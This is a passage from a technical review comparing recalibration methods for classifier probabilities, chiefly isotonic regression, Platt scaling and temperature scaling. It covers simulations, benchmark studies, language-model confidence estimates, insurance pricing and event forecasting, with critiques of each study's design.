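Fernandes Machado and colleagues also concluded that the ECE and the Brier score are poor guides to the true error. Neither conclusion applies to the measures as defined here. Their ECE compares the average score in a bin with the share of cases classified correctly at a 50% cut-off. If a bin's forecasts are all 30% and the event happens 30% of the time, 70% of the classifications are correct, so their formula gives a gap of 40 points for a perfectly calibrated bin. They objected to the Brier score because it exceeded 0.23 even for the true probabilities. That score is the noise term, which cancels when you compare two forecasts of the same events.

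The form of the distortion matters as well as its size. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) simulates a common practice with rare events, training a model on all the positive cases but only some of the negative ones. Keeping one negative in 100 makes the model's odds 100 times too high, so a score of 50% means a true chance of 1%, 90% means 8%, and 99% means 50%. In log-odds, this is the same shift for every score, which Platt scaling can correct exactly if you convert the scores to log-odds first.

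Platt scaling can't fit the true probabilities here when it is applied to the raw scores, because it assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with the score. The log-odds actually rise by 2.2 between scores of 50% and 90%, and by another 2.4 between 90% and 99%. In a simulation with an average event rate of about 0.22% and a million calibration cases, the versions of Platt scaling that didn't first convert the scores to log-odds severely underestimated the chances of the likeliest cases. An isotonic map can follow the curve because it only requires that the probability never fall as the score rises. However, its estimates at the top rest on few events, since a million cases at that rate contain only about 2,200 positives.

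### Random forests

Distorted probabilities are still in the right order, but a trained model also makes ranking errors. *Random Forest Calibration* tests recalibration on random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. Its basic design draws the positive and negative cases from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points. When the classes are equally common, the true probability that a point is positive is the density of the positive cloud there divided by the sum of the two clouds' densities.

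A lower ECE did not reliably mean a smaller distance from the true probability. A small example in the paper, with one input and a few training cases, shows how much the two measures can differ. The figures below are for one class, so they are half the paper's two-class figures. A tree with a single leaf gives every case the same forecast.

| Tree | Calibration error (squared) | Error from grouping unlike cases | Mean squared distance from the truth |
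|---|---|---|---|
| Single leaf | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| One split | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.015 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.205 |

The single leaf is the best-calibrated tree, although its forecasts are five times as far from the true probabilities as those of the tree with one split. An ECE estimates only the calibration column, and its estimate includes sampling error.

*Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) reports the same problem in simulations with tree-based models, and recommends choosing a model's settings so that the spread of its scores matches the spread of the true probabilities. In the simulations with a single decision tree, this reduced predictive performance only slightly. But a matching spread doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Someone who forecast 60% on 40 days picked at random and 10% on the other 60 would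 have the same spread of forecasts as Ben but no skill. With real data, you would also have to guess the true spread.

In one experiment, the researchers moved the two clouds apart in 20 steps, from complete overlap to none, with 1,000 cases and 2, 5, 10 or 20 inputs. When the clouds overlapped almost completely, every recalibration method beat the default forest, mainly when there were few inputs. The true chance is then close to 50% everywhere, but the default forest's deep trees fit the noise and give extreme probabilities. Limiting tree depth also worked.

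At intermediate overlap, the forecasts were farthest from the true probabilities, increasingly so with more inputs, yet the ECE tended to be lowest. With little overlap and few inputs, the forecasts were closer to the truth but the ECE was higher. The researchers averaged only five runs, and they say they couldn't check the ECE because they didn't know the true calibration error. They could have found a nearly exact value by simulating a test set of a million cases.

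One experiment varied the calibration set from 2% to 100% of the size of the training set, with the training and test sets held fixed and results averaged over 100 runs. It made the problem harder by giving each class four clouds, and it doubled the amount of data. At 2%, the map was fitted to at most about 20 cases.

Isotonic regression did worse than its competitors with little calibration data but did well with a lot. A one-parameter adjustment designed for forests needed the least data to reach a stable, low distance from the true probabilities, followed by beta calibration, Platt scaling, Venn–Abers predictors and isotonic regression. A method that first combines the rankings of the individual trees and then fits an isotonic map needed the most.

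No method got as close to the true probabilities as a forest with well-chosen settings, even when the calibration set was as large as the training set. In plots against the true probabilities, the default forest's scores were widely scattered around the diagonal, with no visible bias. Choosing a suitable tree depth or growing more trees reduced the scatter. Recalibration can't do that, and it has little else to correct when the scores have little bias, which may explain why the well-chosen settings worked better.

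The methods ranked differently on the ECE. The researchers attribute this to how each method spreads its predictions, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is low when most predictions fall on a few values, and it was 3.3 for isotonic regression, 4.2 for Venn–Abers predictors and 6.5 for Platt scaling. If these figures are in bits, they can't refer to the 20 bins of the ECE, which have an entropy of at most 4.3 bits. They still show that isotonic regression concentrates its predictions, so each value is based on many cases. This lowers the ECE without necessarily bringing the forecasts closer to the truth.

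### Informative and uninformative inputs

Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, asked whether irrelevant inputs change the comparison between Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They generated 1,000 cases with ten inputs, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A case was positive if its first two inputs added up to more than 1, so the other eight were irrelevant. They trained five kinds of model, once on the two informative inputs and once on all ten, and evaluated each with five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times.

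The rule determines every outcome, so each true probability is 0 or 1 and the noise term in the Brier score is zero. The score therefore equals the mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, which lets you compare it with the ECE.

| Model | Inputs | ECE, raw | ECE, isotonic | Distance, raw | Distance, Platt | Distance, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
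| Random forest | 10 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Support vector machine | 10 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 0.134 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Boosted trees | 2 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
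| Boosted trees | 10 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Neural network | 2 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Neural network | 10 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in all ten rows of Sinaga and Nair's table, though they say it won in 18 of 20 conditions, which doesn't match. Its lead over Platt scaling in distance from the true probabilities was large only for logistic regression. Compared with the raw scores, it helped random forests and logistic regression a great deal, neural networks somewhat, and the other two models not at all.

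The ECE was again misleading in places. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of the two-input support vector machine by more than a quarter without bringing its forecasts any closer to the true probabilities. With all ten inputs, the raw logistic regression had almost four times the ECE of the raw support vector machine, but its forecasts were only about a quarter farther from the true probabilities.

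The effect of irrelevant inputs on the value of recalibration depended on the model. They made recalibration much more useful for the random forest, whose raw scores got far worse, and less useful for logistic regression and the neural network. In all five models, the recalibrated scores were further from the true probabilities with ten inputs than with two, because the extra inputs had damaged the ranking, which an isotonic map can't repair.

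The fixed rule also favours isotonic regression. When a model ranks the cases almost perfectly, the ideal map is a single jump from 0 to 1, which an isotonic fit can reproduce with two blocks. Isotonic regression tends to give forecasts of 0% and 100% at the ends, which is a weakness in most problems but correct here. Even so, Platt scaling had a slightly better log loss for the ten-input random forest (0.104 against 0.113), and the isotonic result varied almost three times as much from run to run.

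All 50 runs for each model used the same 1,000 cases, so they weren't independent, and the paper's significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment also didn't vary the number of calibration cases, so it doesn't test Sinaga and Nair's recommendation to use Platt scaling when there are fewer than 500.

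## Benchmark comparisons on held-out data

Benchmarks replace the simulated data with many real data sets. Researchers fit each correction on one set of cases and compare scores on another.

### Ten kinds of model in 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tuned ten kinds of classifier on eight yes-or-no problems, including census records, letter recognition, particle physics and medicine. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 1,000 held-out cases and measured squared error on large test sets.

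Boosted trees, boosted stumps, support vector machines and naive Bayes gained most from recalibration. Random forests gained a little. Their scores rarely come near 0 or 1, as scikit-learn's calibration guide shows, because a forest scores 0 only if every tree does. Bagged trees barely changed, and neural networks got slightly worse. Recalibration mattered much less for single decision trees, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar training cases.

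Random forests, neural networks and bagged trees gave the best raw probabilities, but after recalibration boosted trees beat the other nine kinds of model. Boosted trees already ranked cases well, and an order-preserving map could correct their probabilities.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression worked almost equally well for boosted trees. In a separate test with three-fold cross-validation, each cut log loss by about 21% and squared error by about 13%. Platt scaling had the lower log loss on six of the eight problems, but by small margins. The researchers didn't let any model forecast exactly 0 or 1, so isotonic regression never had an infinite log loss.

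They also varied the size of the calibration set for boosted trees, doubling it repeatedly from 32 to 8,192 cases and running ten trials on each problem. Both corrections helped even with very small sets. Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling only once the set reached about 2,000 cases.

This crossover depends on how well an S-curve suits the model, and S-curves suit boosted trees unusually well. By the approximation used earlier, an isotonic fit to 2,000 cases has a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. A crossover at that size suggests that the best S-curves missed the true curves by only about three points. With only 1,000 calibration cases, isotonic regression did somewhat better than Platt scaling on bagged trees, neural networks, nearest-neighbour models, single trees, logistic regression and naive Bayes, so the crossover for those models must come earlier.

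### Twenty-one classifiers in 2026

Manokhin and Grønhaug ran a much larger comparison, with 21 classifiers on 30 yes-or-no problems from TabArena, a public collection of prediction tasks on tables of data. They divided each data set into five folds and used each in turn as the test set. They held back some cases from the other four folds to fit five corrections: isotonic regression, Platt scaling, beta calibration, Venn–Abers predictors and Pearsonify, a recent software package that turns intervals around the predictions into probabilities.

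The table shows how each correction changed the score relative to the same classifier without it. The averages cover all classifiers, data sets and folds, for a total of 3,150 comparisons per method.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases with a better Brier score | Average change in log loss | Share of cases with a better log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | −3.74% | 52.5% | slight rise | – |
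| Venn–Abers | −4.14% | 54.2% | −14.17% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −3.91% | 57.5% | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | smaller fall | – | −9.75% | 49.8% |
| Pearsonify | rise | – | large rise | – |

Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.74% on average but improved it in barely more than half of the comparisons, so a few large gains must account for much of the average.

Those gains went mainly to weak models. Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a basic neural network tended to have a worse log loss than a constant forecast of the overall frequency, so recalibration had a lot to correct. Three of the four strongest models seldom improved in log loss, and their raw versions ranked above their recalibrated ones. These were TabICL, a neural network pretrained on many tables so that it can predict a new one without further training; CatBoost, which builds boosted trees; and the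 explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. The fourth, TabPFN, is a pretrained network like TabICL, and it ranked higher with beta calibration than without it.

The average also depends on the choice of models. One of the 21 "classifiers" is the constant forecast, which no correction can improve much. The others ran without tuning, and careful tuning might have left less for recalibration to fix. The 3,150 comparisons reuse the same 30 data sets, so they are far from independent, and Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests. The 52.5% share could easily have been below half on other data sets.

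Log loss and the Brier score can disagree because a few confident mistakes can dominate log loss while barely affecting the Brier score. A wrong forecast of 0 or 1 from an isotonic map's end blocks would make log loss infinite, but scoring programs usually replace the zero probability with a tiny number. If that number is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the mistake has a log loss of 36. In a test set of 1,000 cases, it adds 0.036 to the average log loss and only 0.001 to the Brier score. For a model with a log loss of 0.36, that is a 10% rise in log loss.

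Some raw models also make the mistake of forecasting exactly 0% or 100%. A nearest-neighbour model that looks at five neighbours forecasts 0% whenever all five are negative, and it ranked worse on log loss than on Brier score. Venn–Abers predictors never make such forecasts. This probably explains much of their 14% improvement in log loss, which is more than three times their improvement in Brier score. Isotonic recalibration may remove some of a raw model's 0% forecasts, but it adds new ones.

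The recalibrated models were also trained on fewer cases than the raw ones, and the harm from a smaller training set can outweigh the benefit of recalibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. To do so, they would also have needed to score the model trained on the smaller set without recalibrating it.

This comparison is still the right one for someone who has a fixed number of labelled cases and must decide whether to hold some back, but not for judging the isotonic map itself or for someone who gets new labelled cases after training the model.

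### Corrections to frozen models

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using stored predictions from finished models. Every correction starts from the same frozen model, so any change in the score comes from the correction. The paper's roughly 1,800 experiments each pair one model with one data set, and they cover classic models for tabular data, newer ones such as TabICL, and image-recognition networks. One weakness is that the same validation cases were used to choose each model's settings and to fit the corrections.

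The table gives the average improvement, multiplied by 100. Negative numbers mean that the correction made the score worse.

| Models | Experiments | Brier score, isotonic | Brier score, temperature scaling | Brier score, best method | Log loss, isotonic | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic tabular, two classes | 832 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 | −16.2 | 1.81 |
| Newer tabular, two classes | 314 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −2.9 | 1.00 |
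| Image networks, two classes | 13 | 3.02 | 2.81 | 3.48 | −23.4 | 2.87 |
| Classic tabular, several classes | 520 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.65 | −13.9 | 1.34 |
| Newer tabular, several classes | 84 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.03 | −27.7 | 0.20 |
| Image networks, several classes | 20 | 4.16 | 4.09 | 5.17 | −12.2 | 7.28 |
| ImageNet networks, 1,000 classes | 8 | −1.46 | 0.32 | 0.42 | −461.6 | 0.80 |

Isotonic regression improved ECE in all seven rows and the Brier score in five, but it worsened log loss in all seven. The uncertainty is large in several rows. For classic tabular models with two classes, the 95% interval for the Brier improvement runs from −0.20 to 0.66, so the average gain could be zero.

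In that row, no correction reliably beat the uncorrected model. Berta and colleagues also counted how often each method beat the others. The best corrections won about 60% of their comparisons, and the uncorrected model won about half. For the image networks with two classes, the uncorrected model won fewer than 20%.

In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tabular benchmark, isotonic recalibration lowered the Brier score of strong, frozen two-class models by only about 0.0015 on average. Training on fewer cases, to leave some for fitting the map, can easily raise the score by more than that, so recalibration can make a good tabular model worse overall even when the map itself helps.

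With two classes, whether isotonic regression beats Platt scaling depends on the input to Platt scaling's S-curve. scikit-learn applies the curve directly to a model's probabilities. Isotonic regression beat that version in all three benchmarks, with Brier improvements of 0.23, 0.15 and 3.02, compared with 0.16, 0.05 and 1.08 for Platt scaling. Converting the probabilities to log-odds first raised Platt scaling's improvements to 0.30, 0.25 and 3.39, ahead of isotonic regression in every benchmark. A study that finds isotonic regression better may therefore have used the weaker version of Platt scaling.

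Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections work better than stepped ones. They use centred isotonic regression as an example, which is closely related to the smoothed version described earlier. Its average Brier score was better than that of ordinary isotonic regression on all four tabular benchmarks and on ImageNet, but worse on the two smaller image benchmarks. Smoothing seems to help most when the model needs little correction, perhaps because sloped lines preserve the model's distinctions between cases.

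Requiring the corrected probability never to fall as the model's probability rises seems useful in itself. Berta and colleagues used boosted trees to correct a model's probability, which was the trees' only input. On the classic tabular problems with two classes, the trees worked better with this requirement, and better still when they were also shallower.

### Temperature scaling and neural networks

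Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017 for overconfident neural networks, is the usual rival to isotonic regression for these models. It has a single parameter, the temperature T, and divides the log-odds of each probability by it:

g(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / T)).

If T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A forecast of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, becomes 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. A T above 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. With several classes, you divide the logarithm of each class's probability by T, exponentiate, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. You choose T to minimise log loss on the calibration set.

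Temperature scaling fits one parameter, T, so it needs little data, but it can correct only one kind of error. It leaves a 50% forecast at 50% whatever the value of T, so it can't fix forecasts that are too high overall. Such forecasts can arise when people weight the rare class more heavily in training. Suppose one customer in five cancels a contract and you count each of them four times. A customer with a 20% chance of cancelling then scores about 50%. An isotonic map can lower that score to 20%, but temperature scaling leaves it near 50%.

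*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure on a popular data set of telephone customers. The study compared three corrections on the five best classifiers over 15 random seeds. Isotonic regression performed best on four of them. Platt scaling matched it on the worst-calibrated models, where both halved the ECE, but it slightly worsened a boosted model that was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling failed on the class-weighted tree models, whose scores had two peaks.

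Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression and temperature scaling gave almost the same Brier scores on image networks. Most of these networks needed a large correction, and either method made most of it. With several classes, the best method was structured matrix scaling, which adjusts each class's probability using the probabilities of all the others. It limits its many parameters with penalties that depend on the number of classes and cases.

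The exception was ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, where isotonic regression raised the Brier score by 0.015 and cut accuracy by one percentage point. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, improved the Brier score slightly. Isotonic regression needs a separate map for each category, and a calibration set of 10,000 photographs would contain only about ten positive cases for each map.

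The worst results for isotonic regression come from a pre-registered comparison with temperature scaling, *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026), which tested both methods under four conditions within one data set. A positive Brier change means that recalibration made the forecasts worse.

| Condition | Calibration slope, temperature | Calibration slope, isotonic | Brier change, temperature | Brier change, isotonic |
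|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | −0.0002 | 0.0267 |
| C2 | 0.79 | 0.17 | −0.0030 | 0.0558 |
| C3 | 0.95 | 0.27 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 |
| C4 | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.0074 | 0.0405 |

Slopes this far below 1 mean that the recalibrated forecasts were far too extreme. But Virdee doesn't name the data set or the model, describe the four conditions, or give the number of cases, so it is hard to know what the results apply to.

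A correction that raises the expected Brier score by 0.056 must have a typical error of at least 24 percentage points. In the coin-toss calculation, an isotonic fit raises the score by that much with about 15 calibration cases, and by 0.027 with about 40. The calibration set may therefore have been very small, and Virdee mentions limited calibration samples as a reason for leaving out Platt scaling. Alternatively, the relationship between scores and outcomes may have differed between conditions, so that a map fitted under one condition was wrong under another.

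The slopes are also hard to interpret because forecasts of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so a program has to replace them before calculating a slope. Suppose a map gives only those two forecasts, and the event happens in 5% of the first group and 95% of the second. The slope is 0.21 if the program replaces 0 and 1 with 0.000001 and 0.999999, but 0.64 if it uses 0.01 and 0.99. The miscalibration term of the Brier score is at most 0.0025 in both cases.

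Virdee specified the hypotheses before finishing the analysis, but decided to report the conditions separately after seeing that the pooled results hid the reversal in C3. Virdee tested only discrimination for statistical significance and found no difference. The Brier scores and slopes have no confidence intervals.

A recalibrated network matches the labels you give it, which may not be the ones you care about. If 60 of 100 people say that one sentence implies another, a data set may record only "yes". A network calibrated to such labels should be nearly certain whenever the majority answer is predictable, however divided people are.

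*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this gap for vision and language networks in nine configurations. In all nine, the gap remained after temperature scaling and after isotonic regression. On language tasks, isotonic regression left a gap at least as large as temperature scaling did. The average gap after temperature scaling was 0.079 for language and 0.003 for vision. The temperature that best matched the spread of human answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times the one fitted to single labels. With two classes, a ratio of 3.48 would change a 98% forecast to 75%.

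### Language models and the size of the starting error

Language models can state how confident they are in an answer, but these estimates are often badly wrong. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recalibrated the stated confidence of three models on seven data sets, giving 21 comparisons with a wide range of starting errors.

| ECE before recalibration | Comparisons | ECE fell | ECE rose |
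|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Below 0.10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

In the first group, isotonic regression cut the ECE by between 45% and 96%. The largest starting error fell from 0.549 to 0.021. In both failures, the ECE started below 0.015, and in the larger one it rose from 0.005 to 0.026. Errors this small are hard to measure, so chance may explain some of the changes in the second group. On one data set, the ECE stayed at 0.16 and 0.17 for two of the three models. Sampling error in a small test set could alone produce such values, as could an isotonic map fitted to too few cases.

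The researchers report the same findings with Brier scores. After isotonic regression, the model's stated confidence was competitive with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the model will answer correctly. The probe needs access to that activity, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

Isotonic regression suits the stated confidence of language models. These models output the same few round numbers, so the regression has only a few frequencies to estimate and loses few distinctions when it merges blocks.

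A model's confidence can also come from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) compares isotonic regression with Platt scaling on this kind of confidence for school mathematics problems. Isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most. On two of the datasets, GSM8K and SVAMP, the corrections needed larger calibration sets to give a stable improvement.

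Across these benchmarks, a model's initial calibration error predicts how much it gains from recalibration better than its type does. Neural networks gained nothing in 2005, when they were small and well calibrated, but gained a great deal in the later image benchmarks. Strong tabular models, like the 2005 networks, start out well calibrated and have little to gain. This fits the earlier break-even figures, in which the number of calibration cases needed rises steeply as the initial error shrinks.

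### Counting the calibration cases

A calibration set can contain much less information than its number of rows suggests. Image segmentation is an extreme example. A segmentation network predicts whether each pixel belongs to, say, a tumour, so a single 512 by 512 pixel image supplies 262,144 outcomes. But neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same label, and if the network misjudges the edge of one tumour, its predictions for thousands of pixels are wrong together.

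Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, adapt the guarantee for fixed bins to segmentation, where pixels depend on one another. Their error bound grows with the influence each pixel has on the others. They set the bin edges on one group of images, estimate the frequency in each bin on another, and get useful guarantees with only 50 images. They also report that their method outperforms existing corrections. Such a guarantee is harder to get for isotonic regression, because it chooses its blocks from the same dependent outcomes it uses to estimate their frequencies.

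The number of positive cases matters too. At a 1% event rate, 2,000 calibration cases include about 20 positives, so the boosted-tree crossover at 2,000 cases is a poor guide for rare diseases or rare types of fraud. That figure comes from a curve averaged over eight problems, most of them less imbalanced.

### How the score changes the ranking

Isotonic regression usually looks better in studies that report only the ECE than in those that report the Brier score or log loss. The difference is clearest in Berta and colleagues' largest benchmark, which covers 832 experiments on classic tabular models. They ranked 19 corrections and the raw model, with 1 as the best.

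| Method | Rank by ECE | Rank by Brier score | Rank by log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, ten equal-count bins | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Venn–Abers | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Quadratic scaling | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| No correction | 20 | 18 | 16 |

Quadratic scaling is Platt scaling on log-odds with an added squared term. Histogram binning ranked first on the ECE and last on the Brier score because its ten bins discard discrimination, as in Resin's image tests. Binned measures also tend to favour binned corrections. Manokhin and Grønhaug found an even clearer case, in which the constant forecast had the best average rank of all 21 raw classifiers on a similar calibration index.

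Log loss has the opposite bias, since a handful of cases can determine it. *Beyond ECE* (2026) defines a risk measure that becomes large when a model is very confident and wrong, and applies it to XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, on 15 data sets. After isotonic regression, 11 of the data sets counted as risky, compared with 3 after Platt scaling, and on several the measure exceeded 100,000. The paper attributes the risk after isotonic regression to the blocks at exactly 0 and 1.

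With two classes, Venn–Abers predictors can avoid most of this damage. They use the same isotonic fit, and in the three two-class benchmarks of Berta and colleagues they matched or slightly beat ordinary isotonic regression on the Brier score and improved log loss each time. With several classes, where the method needs one predictor per class and a final rescaling, they did much worse. On the classic tabular models, they improved the Brier score by 0.06, compared with 0.45 for ordinary isotonic regression.

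## Insurance prices, event forecasts and markets

Insurers and forecasters have less freedom than the benchmark researchers, who could shuffle their cases and hold out as many as they liked. Insurance claims are rare and vary enormously in size, and event forecasters have to fit the recalibration map to past outcomes and apply it to future ones.

### Motorcycle claims

When prices are auto-calibrated, customers at one price don't subsidise customers at another. Such subsidies let competitors take an insurer's profitable customers. Suppose 1,000 motorcyclists pay $200 a year and another 1,000 pay $400, while claims average $250 per customer in the first group and $350 in the second. Premiums and claims both total $600,000, so the insurer breaks even, but each customer in the second group overpays by $50 to cover the first. A rival that charges $370 can take those customers at a profit, and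 the insurer then loses $50 on each remaining customer. An isotonic map fitted to these customers would change the prices to $250 and $350.

Wüthrich and Ziegel used Swedish motorcycle policies from 1994 to 1998 that covered theft, fire and vandalism but not collisions. Their neural network with all six inputs has 626 adjustable parameters, nearly one for each of the 683 claims.

The network made 656 different predictions. The isotonic fit reduced them to 23 levels, and merging the top two left 22, few enough for a person to look through. The small number of levels is consistent with the theorem that noisy data give few blocks. At the second-highest level, 59,851 kronor, all the owners were men, mostly about 25 years old and living in Sweden's three largest cities, with fairly new motorcycles in the higher risk classes.

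The table compares the network with a generalised linear model, the traditional tool for insurance pricing. Gamma deviance is a loss for positive amounts that depends on the ratio of the claim to the prediction. The typical error is the root mean squared error in kronor.

| Model | Levels | Deviance, raw | Deviance, recalibrated | Typical error, raw | Typical error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
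| Same prediction for everyone | 1 | 2.085 | – | 35,311 | – |
| Generalised linear model | 24 | 1.717 | 1.641 | 32,562 | 31,578 |
| Neural network | 22 | 1.496 | 1.452 | 29,673 | 28,806 |

All these figures are in-sample, so recalibration was bound to improve them. The question is whether it improved them by more than chance would.

For coin tosses, the apparent gain was the noise variance times the expected number of blocks, divided by the number of cases. When the true values rise with the score and the noise is normally distributed, the apparent gain from recalibrating predictions that were already right is one to two times that amount. With 22 to 24 levels and 656 cases, the squared error should fall by 3% to 7% even if there was nothing to correct. It fell by about 6% for both models. This is a rough guide because claim sizes aren't normally distributed, but the table gives no reason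 to think that recalibration would improve predictions of new claims.

The isotonic fit did have one practical advantage over the regression tree that Wüthrich and Ziegel also tried for sorting the network's predictions into bins. The tree's number of bins depended on how they randomly divided the data for cross-validation. One division gave four bins and a deviance of 1.508, and another gave eight bins and 1.466.

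### Recalibrated prices on new policies

Car insurers have enough policies to test recalibration properly. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, tested recalibrated models on a synthetic portfolio of 500,000 Swiss drivers, about 5% of whom made a claim. Because the data are synthetic, every driver's true claim rate is known. Gatti works in the same laboratory at ETH Zurich as Wüthrich.

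The test looks for price levels at which the predictions are too high or too low:

1. Fit the pricing model and its isotonic map on 60% of the policies.
2. Fit a separate model, made of boosted trees, on those policies and another 20%.
3. Mark each price level +1 if the boosted trees predict more claims there, on average, than the price implies, and −1 if they predict fewer.
4. On the last 20% of policies, subtract the expected claims from the actual claims, multiply by the mark, take the average and divide it by its standard error.

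If prices match claims at every level, the test result approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A result below −1.96 or above 1.96 counts as a failure, which happens to a calibrated model about 5% of the time.

Gatti ran the test on six models, each with two ways of splitting the data. All 12 fits failed before recalibration, and 9 still failed afterwards. Only 3 of the 12 recalibrated fits failed an older test by Denuit and colleagues, so a model can pass a weak test while its prices are still wrong.

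A second experiment gives some idea of how large the error is, which a failure alone doesn't show. Gatti kept the models and maps fixed and simulated new claims 100 times for the policies not used in fitting. The table shows the average test result when the models used 60% of the policies. The last two columns come from a similar test that compares predictions with claims driver by driver instead of price level by price level.

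| Model | Price levels, raw | Price levels, recalibrated | Failures in 100, recalibrated | Single drivers, raw | Single drivers, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 10.3 | 1.8 | 46 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| Generalised additive model | 8.6 | 1.5 | 32 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Neural network, stopped early | 6.9 | 2.3 | 65 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Neural network, overfitted | 11.4 | 4.1 | 98 | 13.9 | 11.6 |
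| Boosted trees, stopped early | 6.1 | 3.6 | 96 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Boosted trees, overfitted | 11.4 | 15.4 | 100 | 13.9 | 18.5 |

With 100,000 test policies and about 0.052 claims per policy, a result of 1 means an average gap of about 1.4% of the claim rate, so recalibration cut the linear model's gap from about 14% to 2.5%. The model still failed 46 times in 100, but many insurers would accept an error of 2.5%.

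The driver-by-driver columns measure accuracy more directly, because they give a low-end estimate of the average distance between a driver's price and their true claim rate. By this measure, recalibration made almost no difference to the linear and additive models, improved both neural networks, and made both boosted-tree models worse. The price-level test can't detect these errors. When every driver was charged the same price, the prices passed the test 96 times in 100.

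Gatti fitted each map to the same policies that had trained the model, as Wüthrich and Ziegel had done. This explains why recalibration failed for the overfitted boosted trees, which ranked the training drivers much better than new ones. Gatti also attributes the failure to a ranking that was too far from the true one. A map fitted to separate policies might have done better, but Gatti didn't try one.

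The results were similar on real data from 678,007 French drivers. All 12 fits failed the calibration test before recalibration, and 7 failed it afterwards. For the early-stopped boosted trees with 60% of the data, recalibration strengthened the evidence of miscalibration, lowering the p-value from 0.0003 to 0.0000005.

### Event forecasts by language models

People also ask language models for the probability of future events, such as an election result or a cut in interest rates. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,355 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Polymarket, where they bet money. The researchers developed their corrections on questions settled before August 2025 and tested them on 1,614 questions settled between then and January 2026. These are the Brier scores for seven models.

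| Model | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic | Trained on outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.174 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.136 |

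Isotonic regression improved every model and did at least as well as Platt scaling each time. But Dai and colleagues applied Platt's curve to the probabilities rather than the log-odds, and isotonic regression also beat that version in the benchmarks.

The improvements look less impressive next to a very simple forecast. Only 17% of the test questions ended in "yes", so answering 17% every time would have scored about 0.141. All seven raw models did worse. After isotonic recalibration, five did better, but only Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 0.004. The average forecast of the human crowd scored 0.061. The maps mostly corrected overconfidence and forecasts that were too high overall. All seven models are more than a year old, and newer ones may have different errors to correct.

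The last column shows a method that Dai and colleagues designed. A small language model takes the text of the question and the first model's forecast, and outputs a distribution over the event's probability. The mean of this distribution is the new forecast. They trained the small model on the outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts for each question. The distribution should be narrow if most people say about 60%, for example, and wide if people disagree.

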